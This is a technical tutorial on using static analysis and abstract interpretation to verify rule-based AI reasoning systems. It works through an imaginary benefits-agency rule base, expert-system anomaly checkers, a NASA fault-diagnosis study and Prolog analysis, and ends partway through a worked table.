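# Static Analysis and Abstract Interpretation for Verifying AI Reasoning Systems

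## What an AI reasoning system is and how abstract interpretation works

An AI reasoning system is software that reaches answers by applying explicit rules to stated facts. Some use rules that people wrote, as does much of the software that assesses tax returns or benefit claims. Others use a language model to translate text into logical formulas and a separate program, called a solver, to work out what follows from them. Both designs contain rules that another program can examine before anyone relies on the answers.

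Static analysis derives facts about a program, or a set of rules, from its text, without running it on every input. Abstract interpretation is a form of static analysis that replaces exact sets of states or conclusions with simpler descriptions that cover everything that can happen. The computer scientists Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed it in the late 1970s, and it has mainly been used on programs. *Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 2014) defines it more broadly, as a theory of approximating the mathematical structures behind "complex or infinite systems", a definition that covers sets of inference rules as well as programs.

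*Abstract Interpretation and Applications in Security, Data Science, and Machine Learning* (Urban, 2025) illustrates abstract interpretation with a shopping bill. Four items cost €9.95, €35.85, €24.95 and €4.85, for a total of €75.60. Rounding every price up, to 10, 40, 25 and 5, gives €80 with far less work, and a shopper carrying €80 is sure to have enough. Rounding up can never hide a real shortage, but it can cause a false alarm, which is a warning about something that cannot occur. A shopper with €77, for example, would be warned of a shortage despite having enough money.

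### A benefit-payment rule base

The running example is the rule base of an imaginary benefits agency. X stands for any person.

```
r1   eligible(X)    if  resident(X) and income(X) <= 20,000
r2   eligible(X)    if  carer(X)
r3   pay(X)         if  eligible(X) and not suspended(X)
r4   suspended(X)   if  under_review(X) and not cleared(X)
r5   pay(X)         if  emergency(X)
```

Here "not" is default negation, which means that a person counts as not cleared when the system cannot derive from the facts and rules that she is cleared.

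These five rules and the facts about each claimant make up the theory, the part of the system that holds its knowledge. The inference engine is the program that applies the theory. An error in either can produce the same wrong result. If the agency wrongly stops a payment, r4 may contain a mistake, or the engine may have evaluated "not cleared" before it loaded the clearance records.

Where a language model wrote the rules, the translation is a third thing to check. For example, if the agency's guidance reads "support is open to residents on low incomes and carers", a model could turn this into a single rule that requires residence, a low income and caring duties. The rule is well formed, so any solver will accept it, but it excludes most of the people the guidance was meant to help. The error can be found only by comparing the rule with the English.

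Many systems also contain neural components that supply inputs to the rules. A network might read a scanned payslip and extract the number that r1 compares with 20,000. Misreading 18,000 as 17,000 does not change the result, but misreading 19,900 as 20,100 would wrongly deny the benefit to a resident with no other claim to it. The last part of the system is its output, which consists of the decision and any explanation printed with it. A correct decision can come with a wrong reason, for instance when a letter cites r1 to someone who qualified as a carer.

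Checking these parts separately makes sense because each has its own standard of correctness, but the results then depend on one another. Avionics engineers have long worked this way, and *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes how their tools fit together. Proofs of single C functions made with Frama-C assume that the program has no invalid pointers or arithmetic overflow. The static analyser Astrée establishes this for the whole program. The compiler CompCert then carries the results over to the machine code, provided that the source has no undefined behaviour, which Astrée also establishes. A proof about r1 to r5 likewise assumes that the engine and the translation are faithful, and someone has to verify those assumptions.

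### The conclusions of a rule base

We must define a theory's conclusions exactly before we can approximate them. The definition is simplest without negation, so we assume for now that nobody is under review. Then r4 never applies, the condition "not suspended" always holds, and r3 becomes "pay if eligible".

Let F be the set of facts. One inference step takes a set of statements S and returns the facts plus everything that some rule yields directly from S:

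T(S) = F ∪ { h : some rule has conclusion h and all its conditions hold in S }

Suppose there are three claimants. Ana is a resident with an income of 18,000. Ben is a carer. Cleo is a resident with an income of 25,000 and has an emergency. Applying T repeatedly from the empty set gives the following.

| Application of T | New statements | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the facts about Ana, Ben and Cleo | F |
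| 2 | eligible(Ana), eligible(Ben), pay(Cleo) | r1, r2, r5 |
| 3 | pay(Ana), pay(Ben) | r3 |
| 4 | none | |

The fourth application of the rules does not change the set. A set that the rules leave unchanged is called a fixpoint, and this one contains exactly the conclusions of the theory.

The procedure works because T is monotone, meaning that adding statements to its input never removes any from its output. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that such a function has a least fixpoint, which every other fixpoint contains. In *The Program Logic of Abstract Interpretation*, Baldan, Bruni and colleagues (2026) recall two ways to obtain it. One can iterate from the bottom, as in the table, or take the intersection of all sets S with T(S) ⊆ S, which are the sets closed under the rules. Engines compute the fixpoint by iteration, while the characterisation by closed sets makes safe approximation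 possible.

It matters that the fixpoint is the least one. Imagine a sixth rule which makes a person eligible if his or her partner is eligible, and let Eve and Finn be partners with no other claim. A set in which both are eligible and both receive payments is also a fixpoint, since Eve's eligibility supports Finn's and Finn's supports Eve's. Nothing outside the circle supports either of them. The iteration from the empty set never produces these statements, which is the right result for a benefits agency. (Once reviews are possible again, T is no longer monotone, because a new fact can remove a payment. Default negation therefore needs a treatment of its own.)

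The set of states that a program loop can reach is also a least fixpoint. It is the smallest set that contains the starting states and every state that one iteration of the loop can produce from a state already in the set.

### Abstract domains and the maps between them

With three named claimants, the fixpoint fits in a small table. But a verifier must cover every claimant the agency might ever meet, and those can't all be listed. In *Abstract interpretation*, Cousot and Cousot (1977) proposed running the same kind of iteration on descriptions of sets instead of the sets themselves. They presented this as a unified account of program-analysis techniques that had seemed unrelated.

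The descriptions that an analysis works with form its abstract domain. Intervals of whole numbers are the standard example. A domain has an order, written ⊑, in which a ⊑ b means that a is at least as precise as b, so that [12,000, 25,000] ⊑ [0, 30,000]. Two maps connect the domain with the exact sets:

- The abstraction map α sends a set to its best description. For intervals α(S) runs from the smallest to the largest member of S, so the incomes {12,000, 18,000, 25,000} become [12,000, 25,000].
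- The concretisation map γ sends a description to the set of everything that fits it. Here γ([12,000, 25,000]) has 13,001 members, of which only three were in the original set.

A set c and a description a have to satisfy one condition:

α(c) ⊑ a exactly when c ⊆ γ(a)

A pair of maps with this property is called a Galois connection. The right-hand side means that a safely covers c. The full condition guarantees that α(c) also covers c and is at least as precise as any other safe description. From here on, an over-approximation is any description that covers everything that can happen and perhaps more.

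*A proof-theoretic approach to abstract interpretation* (D'Silva, Palmigiano and colleagues, 2026) treats a finite abstract domain as a small logic. Every description becomes a predicate, every instance of a ⊑ b becomes an axiom by which a(x) entails b(x), and the logic has only the connectives that γ preserves. On this view, an analyser is itself a reasoner, working in a logic that is deliberately limited in what it can express. Intervals, though infinite in number, show which connectives are preserved. The intersection of two intervals is an interval, so "and" is preserved. The union of [0, 10] and [50, 60] is not an interval, so the domain can only approximate "or", and its best approximation here is [0, 60].

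To iterate in the abstract domain one also needs an abstract version of each operation. If f works on exact sets, an operation f♯ on descriptions is a correct approximation of f when

α(f(c)) ⊑ f♯(α(c)) for every c

Abstracting the input and then applying f♯ gives a result that always covers the abstraction of the exact result. If the two are always equal, f♯ is a complete approximation, and the abstraction loses no information that the operation needs.

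Completeness depends on the operation. Rule r1 only compares an income with 20,000, so a domain with the descriptions "at most 20,000", "above 20,000" and "unknown" answers the comparison for any one claimant as well as the exact figure does. If the agency adds a bonus of 500 before the comparison, an income of 19,000 stays under the limit but one of 19,800 crosses it. Both incomes are described as "at most 20,000", so the abstract addition can only return "unknown", even for the claimant on 19,000, where the exact computation gives a definite answer. The addition is still a correct approximation, but it is not complete.

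If each abstract step is correct, so is the result of the whole iteration. Suppose an analysis has found a description a with f♯(a) ⊑ a, so that another abstract step adds nothing new. Then γ(a) is closed under the exact step f, and it contains the least fixpoint because every closed set does. This holds however the analysis found a. Cousot's (2021) lecture *Abstract interpretation* summarizes this property, soundness, as "what is proved is true" and completeness as "what is true can be proved", and notes that static analysis has to do without completeness. Soundness is proved for the engine as modelled, so it may not hold for the real engine if the model is wrong.

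### A balance that never exceeds 1,000

Suppose the agency also keeps a hardship balance for each claimant. The balance starts at 0 and increases by 100 every month that it is below 1,000.

```
balance = 0
while balance < 1000:
    balance = balance + 100
```

The balance takes the values 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000, where it stops. The property to prove is that it never goes above 1,000.

In the interval domain, each step keeps the starting value, cuts the current interval off at 999 (the largest whole number that passes the test), adds 100, and takes the smallest interval containing both results. The first step gives [0, 0], the second [0, 100], the third [0, 200], and the eleventh [0, 1,000]. This interval would complete the proof if it were stable, but it contains 999, which passes the test and becomes 1,099 when 100 is added. The twelfth step therefore gives [0, 1,099], and the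 thirteenth changes nothing.

So the analysis can prove that the balance stays at or below 1,099, but it has to raise a false alarm for "never above 1,000". No real balance is ever 999, but the interval includes that value because it cannot leave out the numbers between 900 and 1,000. Running the program more often, or the analysis for longer, would not help, since the interval is already a fixpoint.

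A second kind of description helps. A domain of congruences records remainders, for instance "multiple of 100". The starting value 0 is a multiple of 100 and adding 100 keeps it one, so this description is stable almost at once. The analysis becomes more precise when each domain is used to refine the other. Cousot gives the example of a number between 3 and 20 that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, which must lie between 5 and 17. In the same way, a balance that is at most 999 and a multiple of 100 is at most 900. Adding 100 gives at most 1,000, so the interval [0, 1,000] is now stable and the property is proved. Combining domains like this is known as a reduced product. For the balance, running the two analyses separately and intersecting the results at the end would also have worked, but only because the largest multiple of 100 up to 1,099 happens to be 1,000. In general, the domains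 have to exchange information during the iteration, or precision lost in one will affect later steps before the other can correct it.

Twelve rounds take little computation, but with a limit of one billion the same analysis would need about ten million rounds, and with no limit it would never finish. Widening solves this problem. A widening operator ∇ takes the previous description and the new one and returns a description that covers both, and any sequence built with it is guaranteed to stop changing after finitely many steps. The usual widening on intervals keeps each bound that stayed the same and substitutes infinity for each bound that moved.

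For the balance, widening would act at the second round. The upper bound has grown from 0 to 100, so the result jumps to [0, +∞]. One more ordinary step gives [0, 1,099], which lies inside [0, +∞], so the analysis has a safe answer after about three rounds, whatever the limit in the program. But [0, +∞] is useless for checking the property in question. A narrowing operator refines a safe description by replacing the infinite bound with the finite one from the extra step, and it is also certain to stop. Here it gives [0, 1,099], or [0, 1,000] if the congruence is available. Narrowing can recover precision lost to widening, but it cannot show that the balance is a multiple of 100, because plain intervals never recorded that.

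The same limit appears in a loop that Baldan and colleagues analyse. Initially, x is −4 and z is 0. While x is below 5, the loop sets z to x·x and adds 1 to x. Widening takes x to [−4, +∞] and, after a second application, z to [−∞, +∞]. One narrowing step reduces these to [−4, 5] and [−16, 16]. But z is always a square, so its true range is 0 to 16. The analysis includes negative values because it multiplies [−4, 4] by [−4, 4] as though the two factors were independent, and gets −16 from −4 times 4.

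Here we can keep the same domain, treat x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0 as separate cases, square each, and join the results to get [0, 16]. Reasoning by cases is not always sound in an abstract domain, however. Baldan and colleagues give the example of a domain that can describe "negative" and "positive" but not "not zero". The square is positive in both cases, but their join in this domain is "any integer", so reasoning by cases would wrongly conclude that the square of any integer is positive, even though zero squared is zero. To prevent this, they add a side condition called density. It uses a fixed set of basic descriptions from which the domain builds all others, and allows the join only if every basic description that fits under the joined case already fits under one of the separate cases. Splitting an interval at zero, with zero in both halves, meets this condition.

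### Why approximation is necessary

Although the false alarm on the balance was avoidable, false alarms in general are unavoidable because of Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

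Suppose a checker could always decide whether a program ever pays a suspended person. For any program P, we could write a new program that first runs P with all its outputs discarded and then pays a suspended person. The new program makes that payment if and only if P halts. Checking it would therefore decide whether P halts, but Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every program.

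A tool therefore has to compromise, and Urban and Miné list three ways. It can give up full automation and rely on human help, give up generality and handle only some programs, or give up completeness and sometimes reject a correct program or fail to terminate. Abstract interpretation keeps automation, termination and soundness, but it produces false alarms. A tool could also give up soundness, as many commercial analysers have done, according to Cousot. A report of no errors from one of these analysers is no evidence that a program is correct.

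Rice's theorem doesn't limit the analysis of r1 to r5 for a single claimant, because those rules depend on only six yes-or-no questions (resident, income within the limit, carer, under review, cleared, emergency), and a computer can quickly check all 64 combinations. The theorem does apply to the inference engine, which is an ordinary program, and to rule languages that can count without bound or build ever larger terms, since a theory in such a language can do whatever a program can. For less expressive languages, the obstacle is the amount of computation required. Urban and Miné note that even when variables have a finite range, as 32-bit integers do, computing with exact sets of values is extremely computationally intensive.

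Checking all 64 combinations would be a small example of model checking, which explores every state of a finite model. Its verdicts are sound and complete only with respect to that model. In this case, someone had to decide that "income within the limit" could replace the income itself. That is correct for r1 as it stands, but it would become wrong if the agency made the limit depend on household size. When the state space is too large, a common fallback is bounded model checking, which follows executions for a fixed number of steps. For the balance with a limit of one billion, a thousand steps would reach only 100,000 and prove nothing about the rest.

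Testing tries some inputs and observes the outcome. It is good at refuting safety properties, those of the form "nothing bad ever happens", which Urban characterises as properties that one finite bad run is enough to refute. For example, a single test in which a suspended claimant gets paid refutes the property that suspended claimants are never paid, but a thousand tests without such a payment don't prove it unless they cover every possibility.

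Interactive proof is at the other end. In a proof assistant such as Coq, a person builds the argument with the machine's help, and a small core program checks every step. Only the user's ingenuity and patience limit what can be proved this way, and the results can be very strong. For example, the developers of CompCert proved in Coq that their compiler preserves the meaning of the programs it translates, though this took what Urban and Miné call a "massive proof effort".

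Static analysis requires much less work from its user. Astrée analyzes C programs of a few million lines without annotations and, according to Urban and Miné, with very few false alarms. Most of the work went into building the analyzer, which combines over 40 abstract domains, each designed for a particular pattern in embedded control software. A similar analyzer for rule bases would need descriptions that suit rules, as "multiple of 100" suited the balance.

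## Deciding which properties of a rule base to check

The right abstract domain depends on the property to prove, so analysts need to choose the properties first. Some properties, such as freedom from contradiction, apply to any rule base. Others, such as the benefits agency's policy on whom it must not pay, are specific to one application.

In *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992) defined the general properties for expert systems, the rule-based advisory programs of that period. Their definitions start from an environment, which is a set of facts that a user might supply. Domain experts list the combinations of statements that cannot hold together, such as a person being both male and pregnant. An environment is permissible if it contains none of these combinations.

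In the table below, E is any permissible environment, and C(E) is E plus everything the rules derive from it. The final conclusions are the ones the system is meant to produce, which for the agency is pay(X).

| Property | Formal statement | What proves it |
|---|---|---|
| No contradiction | for every E, C(E) contains no impossible combination | over-approximation of C(E) |
| Safety | for every E, C(E) does not contain both A and B | over-approximation of C(E) |
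| No type errors | for every E and every p(v) in C(E), v lies in the declared range of p | over-approximation of C(E) |
| Reachability | for each final conclusion g, some E has g in C(E) | under-approximation of C(E) |
| No missing cases | for every E, C(E) contains a final conclusion | under-approximation of C(E) |
| Redundancy of a rule r | for every E, deleting r leaves the final conclusions in C(E) unchanged | under-approximation of what the other rules derive |
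| No circularity | no chain of rules, each supplying a condition of the next, returns to its start | over-approximation of the links between rules |
| Termination | no E allows an infinite sequence of inference steps | over-approximation of the possible steps |

Over-approximations prove that something never happens. If a set that includes all of C(E) lacks a forbidden combination, C(E) lacks it too. Checking for a required conclusion requires an under-approximation, which includes only things that can happen but may miss some. If this smaller set contains the conclusion, so does C(E).

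### Two-line examples

This pair of rules can produce a contradiction:

```
pay(X)     if  carer(X)
refuse(X)  if  income(X) > 50,000
```

A carer who earns 60,000 receives both "pay" and "refuse". A checker can report this conflict only if someone has declared that the two decisions exclude each other, because the engine treats them as unrelated words. The over-approximation must also record which conclusions occur together. If it records only that some claimants may receive "pay" and some may receive "refuse", the checker will raise an alarm about every rule base that makes both decisions, even if no claimant can receive both.

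A safety property has the same logical form, but the ban comes from policy:

```
pay(X)  if  carer(X)
never:  pay(X) and deceased(X)
```

The analysis over-approximates the payments the rules can make, and the result includes a payment to a dead carer. This alarm is genuine unless the combination of inputs that produces the payment cannot occur in the agency's records.

Type errors include values outside their declared range:

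```
supplement(X, 2,500 - income(X)/10)  if  carer(X)
range of the supplement:  0 to 2,500
```

For incomes from 0 to 50,000, interval analysis puts the supplement between −2,500 and 2,500. An income of 30,000 does produce a supplement of −500.

Some conclusions are unreachable because a rule further back can never apply:

```
assessed(X)  if  income(X) < 0
priority(X)  if  assessed(X) and carer(X)
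```

If incomes are never negative, an over-approximation proves that nobody gets priority. One example claimant is enough to prove that a conclusion is reachable.

Missing cases often sit at a boundary:

```
band(X, low)   if  income(X) < 20,000
band(X, high)  if  income(X) > 20,000
```

A claimant with an income of exactly 20,000 gets no band. An over-approximation cannot rule out such gaps, because it may include a band that the rules never derive. Rules r1 to r5 also have missing cases, since they reach no final conclusion about a resident with an income of 25,000 and no other claim. The agency presumably treats the lack of a conclusion as a refusal, but it has no rule to that effect.

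For redundancy, suppose someone adds a rule r6 to the agency's rule base:

```
r2   eligible(X)  if  carer(X)
r6   eligible(X)  if  carer(X) and income(X) <= 10,000
```

If the conditions of r6 hold for some X in a set of statements S, then S contains carer(X), so r2 also yields eligible(X). The inference step T(S) is therefore the same with or without r6 for every S, and so are the conclusions of the theory. This is subsumption, the simplest kind of redundancy, in which two rules share a conclusion and one has all the conditions of the other and more. Redundancy can also involve longer chains. For example, a rule from a to c is redundant if other rules lead from a to b and from b to c.

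Preece and colleagues call such findings anomalies and treat them as signs of probable errors. Whoever wrote r6 may have meant to restrict the carers' route to low incomes and forgotten to delete r2. In that case the agency is paying well-off carers against its own policy, and deleting r6 as superfluous would remove the only evidence of the mistake.

Circularity needs only two rules:

```
registered(X)  if  insured(X)
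insured(X)     if  registered(X)
```

Iteration from the empty set can handle this pair of rules, but an engine that works backwards from a question may loop forever. To prove that a rule base has no such loop, a checker can build a graph with an arrow from one rule to another wherever the first might supply a condition of the second. If the graph has no cycle, neither do the rules, even if some of the arrows represent dependencies that don't exist.

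Termination is a separate question:

```
review(X, 1)      if  carer(X)
review(X, N + 1)  if  review(X, N)
```

These rules schedule reviews without end. Adding the condition N < 12 to the second rule stops it after twelve reviews, although the rule still triggers itself. The usual way to prove termination is to find a quantity that every possible step reduces and that cannot fall forever, such as the number of reviews left to schedule.

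### How default negation reverses the direction

Preece and colleagues assume that inference is monotone, but inference from the agency's rules is not monotone once reviews are possible. In *Verification and correctness issues for nonmonotonic knowledge bases*, Antoniou noted that the field had paid little attention to knowledge bases with defaults, and classified the anomalies that can occur in them. Defaults also change the direction in which an analysis has to approximate.

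Write p⁺ for an over-approximation of the people to whom p applies, and p⁻ for an under-approximation. An over-approximation of "pay" may leave out an eligible person only if she is certainly suspended. With "\" for removing one set from another, this gives

pay⁺ = (eligible⁺ \ suspended⁻) ∪ emergency⁺

suspended⁻ = under_review⁻ \ cleared⁺

Each "not" reverses the direction of the bound required. An upper bound on "pay" requires a lower bound on "suspended", which requires an upper bound on "cleared".

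Getting this wrong makes the analysis unsound. Suppose Dan and Gita are both eligible and both under review, neither has an emergency, and only Gita is cleared. The rules suspend Dan and pay Gita. An analysis that ignores clearance records over-approximates "suspended" as {Dan, Gita}. Removing both from the eligible claimants leaves nobody, so the analysis would wrongly conclude that neither gets paid. Without clearance records, the only safe under-approximation of "suspended" here is the empty set. Using it gives pay⁺ = {Dan, Gita}, which includes a false alarm about Dan but does not miss Gita's payment.

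This scheme requires evaluating "cleared" first, then "suspended", then "pay". No such order exists when a conclusion depends on its own negation. This happens in odd loops, which can leave an answer set program with no consistent set of conclusions.

### A payment that breaks the agency's policy

The agency's policy is not to pay anyone who is under review and has not been cleared. Formally, for every permissible E, if C(E) contains both pay(X) and under_review(X), it also contains cleared(X).

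To check this, we assume that X is under review and not cleared, and leave every other fact open. Rule r4 then certainly suspends X, so X belongs to suspended⁻ and r3 cannot pay her, however she qualified. That leaves r5, which tests only for an emergency. Since X may have one, pay⁺ contains X and the proof fails.

A failed proof might be a false alarm, so the next step is to look for an actual case. Take Cleo, who already has an emergency, and put her under review without clearing her:

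```
facts:  resident(Cleo), income(Cleo) = 25,000,
        emergency(Cleo), under_review(Cleo)
r4:     suspended(Cleo)
r5:     pay(Cleo)
```

This is a genuine counterexample, and it does not depend on her residence or income. Of the 64 combinations of yes-or-no facts about a claimant, 8 break the policy. These are the combinations in which the claimant is under review, not cleared and in an emergency, whatever the other three facts are.

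The analysis cannot determine whether r5 or the policy is wrong. If a suspension should stop every payment, r5 needs the extra condition "not suspended(X)", which makes the property hold in all 64 cases. If emergency payments should continue during a review, r5 is right and the policy needs an exception.

### The expert-system checkers

Programs that look for anomalies date back to the early 1980s. Preece and colleagues compared five of them, including COVER, which their own group built.

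| Program | Anomalies it detects | Method | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule Checker Program (Stanford, 1982) | duplicate, subsumed and conflicting pairs; missing rules within a group | one table of conditions per group of rules | n(n−1)/2 comparisons for n rules; for missing rules, every combination of values |
| CHECK (Lockheed, 1985) | duplicate, subsumed and conflicting pairs; circularity; missing values; some unusable rules | three tables that compare conditions and conclusions | n(n−1)/2 comparisons per table |
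| KB-Reducer (AT&T Bell Laboratories, 1987) | redundancy and contradiction across chains; rules that cannot fire; circularity | finds the minimal sets of inputs behind each conclusion | 10 CPU hours for 570 rules |
| EVA (Lockheed) | redundancy and contradiction across chains; circularity; missing values; some unusable rules | mainly theorem proving | intractable in the worst case; no published results on large real rule bases |
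| COVER (Concordia University) | redundancy, contradiction, circularity and missing rules, all across chains | backward search for sets of inputs, with heuristics for missing rules | minutes for the simplest checks, often hours for the full one |

The Stanford program checked ONCOCIN, an expert system for cancer treatment. Like CHECK, it compares rules in pairs, which needs little computation but misses any redundancy that takes three rules to produce. CHECK reports a conflict between two rules with opposite conclusions only if their conditions are identical, so it overlooks a conflict between a rule that requires P and Q and one that requires only Q.

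KB-Reducer was the first published program to extend these checks to whole chains of rules. For every conclusion it computes a label, which lists the minimal combinations of inputs that produce the conclusion. For a negated conclusion it negates the label, and since it treats an input as false when nobody supplies it, it can handle r3 and r4. Worked out by hand, the label for pay(X) in the agency's rule base has five entries:

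- resident, income within the limit, not under review
- resident, income within the limit, cleared
- carer, not under review
- carer, cleared
- emergency

The last entry does not mention a review. If the agency declared "pay" and "suspended" incompatible, KB-Reducer would compare this entry with the label for "suspended", which is "under review, not cleared". Both can hold at once, so the program would report a potential contradiction. It would find the r5 violation without an approximation because its labels are exact.

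Exact checking takes a lot of computation, however. For the 570 rules in the table, KB-Reducer generated 35,000 combinations of inputs. Each input can be required true, required false or left open, so the worst case for n inputs is 3ⁿ combinations. Allen Ginsberg, who developed the program, expected the worst case to be rare because nobody writes the millions of rules needed to distinguish so many cases.

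EVA tests whether a rule is redundant by deleting it, assuming its conditions hold for an arbitrary individual, and trying to prove its conclusion from the remaining rules. For r6, this means assuming a carer with a low income and deriving "eligible" from r2. To find contradictions, EVA takes each forbidden combination as a goal and works backwards to the inputs that would produce it.

Missing rules are the hardest anomaly to find by enumeration. For one rule base with 144 rules and 49 parameters of three values each, the Stanford method would have to examine 3⁴⁹ combinations, or about 2.4 × 10²³. COVER generated about 11,000, because it combines only parameters that existing rules relate to one another. It also starts with small combinations, so after finding a gap it doesn't have to examine every larger combination that contains it. However, COVER may miss a case that depends on two parameters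 if no existing rule relates them.

Less is known about how many real errors such programs find. In *Building the Right System Right*, Preece later examined the known studies of their effectiveness and judged the state of knowledge "very restricted and sparse".

### Errors in a NASA rule base

In *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*, Rushby and Crow (1990) examined in detail a prototype that diagnosed faults in NASA's Manned Maneuvering Unit, a backpack with 24 gas thrusters that let an astronaut fly outside a spacecraft. The unit had two control systems, side A and side B, and the prototype compared each side's thruster commands with the expected ones. When it detected a fault, it tested both sides in backup mode and selected one that worked.

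The prototype has 104 rules in CLIPS, a language in which rules add and delete facts. When several rules apply at once, the engine chooses one, and the choice can affect the result.

Rushby and Crow used a CLIPS checking utility, text searches and manual inspection to find several errors without running the program. Four facts appeared in the conclusions of rules but not in the conditions of any rule. Two rules had the same name. One rule asserted "checking thruster", but other rules matched on "checking thrusters". Four gyroscope rules required automatic attitude hold to be off, while all the others required it to be on. One fuel rule lacked a check for an earlier failure, which its counterparts included.

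Testing revealed more serious faults. The researchers divided the inputs into 11 classes, each of which the program should treat uniformly, and it failed on four. With no command from the pilot or the gyroscopes, it entered an infinite loop. With more than one command, it reported that everything was in order without testing anything. In the other two failing classes, it reported a failure of both sides before testing the second.

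They also tried to verify that the program followed its intended recovery procedure. Their method, weak verification, proves only what holds whichever applicable rule the engine selects, so it over-approximates the engine's behaviour. To prove that a property I is invariant, one shows that I holds of the initial facts and that every applicable rule preserves it:

I(W₀), and if I(W) holds and rule k applies to W, then I(W′) holds

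Here W₀ is the initial set of facts and W′ is the set after k has changed W. The rules can also differ in priority, but weak verification ignores this too.

The attempt failed because the recovery procedure depended on rule order. A rule that declared the suspect side good became applicable at the same time as the rules that tested that side. The tests ran first only because they appeared earlier in the file, and the CLIPS documentation warned that CLIPS did not guarantee this order. When Rushby and Crow put the recovery rules first, the program marked side A as suspect, then declared it good without testing it in backup mode, although it was faulty.

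The number of errors is weak evidence about expert systems in general, because the rule base was a demonstration prototype that nobody had tested exhaustively, and its task was a fixed procedure that Rushby and Crow reproduced in about 100 lines of BASIC. The dependence on order matters more widely, because it can arise in any engine that chooses between rules that change each other's conditions. *Approximate declarative semantics for rule base anomalies* describes the related problem that inconsistency and redundancy are hard even to define without a precise semantics for the rule language.

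### What a specification must add

Suppose someone mistypes the income limit in r1 as 2,000. The rules contain no new contradiction, redundancy or loop, and "pay" is still reachable, but most of the residents who should qualify under r1 lose their benefit. The general checks miss this error because they compare rules with one another and with declared types and ranges, not with the agency's policy.

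Anomaly checks also do not show how a system reaches its goals on given data at run time, or whether its designers would accept that method, as Preece, Grossner and Radhakrishnan (1996) point out in *Validating dynamic properties of rule-based systems*. In the NASA prototype, the recovery strategy was questionable. After a fault in normal operation, the program first tried the backup mode of the side that had just failed. Rushby and Crow thought this side was probably faulty in backup mode too, and that testing it exposed the astronaut to needless risk. An anomaly check would not detect this problem in rules that implemented the strategy perfectly.

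A specification has to state what the system is for. Rushby and Crow proposed four minimum requirements for fault-recovery systems. The system must detect every fault in a stated class and must not report faults that do not exist. Recovery must leave the equipment working, or at least safe, and the recovery process must never create an unsafe state.

For the agency, the ban on payments during a review covers only half of what the policy requires, because a rule base that pays nobody satisfies it. The specification also needs a duty to pay, for instance that every resident with an income of at most 20,000 who is not under review receives the benefit. This requirement exposes the mistyped limit at once, with a resident on 18,000 as the counterexample. Proving it takes an under-approximation of "pay", and default negation reverses the direction again:

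pay⁻ = (eligible⁻ \ suspended⁺) ∪ emergency⁻

An analyser that checks both the ban and the duty must therefore compute an upper and a lower bound for "suspended".

The agency must also state which inputs can occur together, whether the absence of a decision counts as a refusal, and what its engine guarantees about the order of rules. The 20,000 limit in the duty to pay should come from the published guidance. If whoever writes the specification copies the limit from r1 instead, the requirement will contain the same typing error and the proof will succeed despite it.

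## Running abstract interpretation on a logic program

We could work out bounds on "pay" and "suspended" by hand because the agency has only five rules. Larger rule bases need an algorithm that derives such bounds from the text of the rules. Most of these algorithms come from logic programming, and r1 to r5 are already almost a logic program. Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, writes ":-" for "if" and a comma for "and". It works backwards from a question, or goal. To answer pay(X), it finds the rules that conclude "pay" and tries their conditions from left to right, giving values to variables as it goes.

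Ciao is a Prolog system with its own static analyser. The analyser is built around PLAI, an algorithm that Muthukumar and Hermenegildo developed around 1990. PLAI starts from the goal and works through the rules as Prolog does, but with abstract descriptions instead of values. Arias and Carro (2019) explain in *Evaluation of the Implementation of an Abstract Interpretation Algorithm using Tabled CLP* that starting from the goal restricts the computation to what the query requires.

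### From an abstract query to an abstract answer

An abstract query consists of a goal and a description of its variables at the time of the call. Suppose the domain records whether a variable is free (no value yet), ground (a value containing no free variables) or "any" (unknown). The agency wants a list of everyone it must pay, so the goal is pay(X) and X is free. PLAI then proceeds as follows.

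1. **Entry.** For each rule whose conclusion matches the goal, PLAI translates the description into the variables of that rule. Both r3 and r5 match, and in both X is free on entry.
2. **Body.** PLAI goes through the conditions from left to right, and the description after one condition is the description before the next. The first condition of r3 is eligible(X), which PLAI analyses as a new goal with X free. The facts behind r1 and r2 name particular people, so X comes back ground. The second condition, "not suspended(X)", is only a test and leaves X as it was.
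3. **Exit.** PLAI keeps the variables that occur in the rule's conclusion and translates their descriptions back into the variables of the goal. X is ground after r3, and also after r5, because the emergency facts name people too.
4. **Join.** PLAI takes the smallest description that covers the results of all matching rules, which here is "ground".
5. **Extension.** Whoever called pay(X) may know things about other variables, and PLAI adds the new result to that description.

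The result is a triple consisting of the goal pay(X), the call description "X is free" and the success description "X is ground". PLAI stores such a triple for every goal it analyzes, including suspended(X), which it reaches only when X is ground.

That last fact matters for correctness because "not suspended(X)" tests whether Dan is suspended when X is Dan, but whether anyone is suspended when X is free. With X free, a single suspension would make the condition fail and stop every payment under r3. Swapping the two conditions of r3 would introduce this error. The rule would read the same in English, but PLAI would report a call to suspended(X) with X free.

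The same five steps work for domains other than groundness. Each new domain needs only its own versions of a few operations, such as the join and the translations on entry and exit.

Amato and Scozzari (2009) explain in *Optimality in goal-dependent analysis of Sharing* that an analysis can lose precision when a call returns. The analysis handles many calls at once and may combine one call with the result of another. Suppose one call passes period(2026, M) with the month free, another passes period(Y, march) with the year free, and the predicate fills in neither variable. Combining the first call with the second result gives period(2026, march), which neither call returned. Matching prevents this by accepting a result only if it is at least as specific as the call. The second result leaves the year open, so it cannot belong to a call that had already fixed the year. PLAI used matching from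 early on, but Amato and Scozzari show that its matching operator for one common domain was not the most precise possible, and they construct one that is.

### A recursive rule traced by hand

Suppose the agency adds up a claimant's payments with a recursive predicate. In Prolog, [] is the empty list, and [P | Ps] is a list with first element P and remainder Ps.

```
total([], 0)
total([P | Ps], T)  if  total(Ps, T0) and T = P + T0
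```

The domain for this trace consists of types. The type "zero" is a subtype of "nat" (whole numbers from 0 up), which is a subtype of "int" (all whole numbers), and "none" describes a call that returns no answer. The abstract query is total(L, T), where L is a list of nat and T is free.

The second rule calls total again on a shorter list of nat. This call matches the one PLAI is already analysing except for variable names, so PLAI doesn't follow the recursion further. Instead, it uses the result stored so far and repeats the pass until that result stops changing. It gets a useful starting value by analysing the non-recursive rules first.

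| Pass | Stored result for T0 | Second rule gives T | Join with the first rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| first rule only | | | zero |
| 1 | zero | nat + zero = nat | nat |
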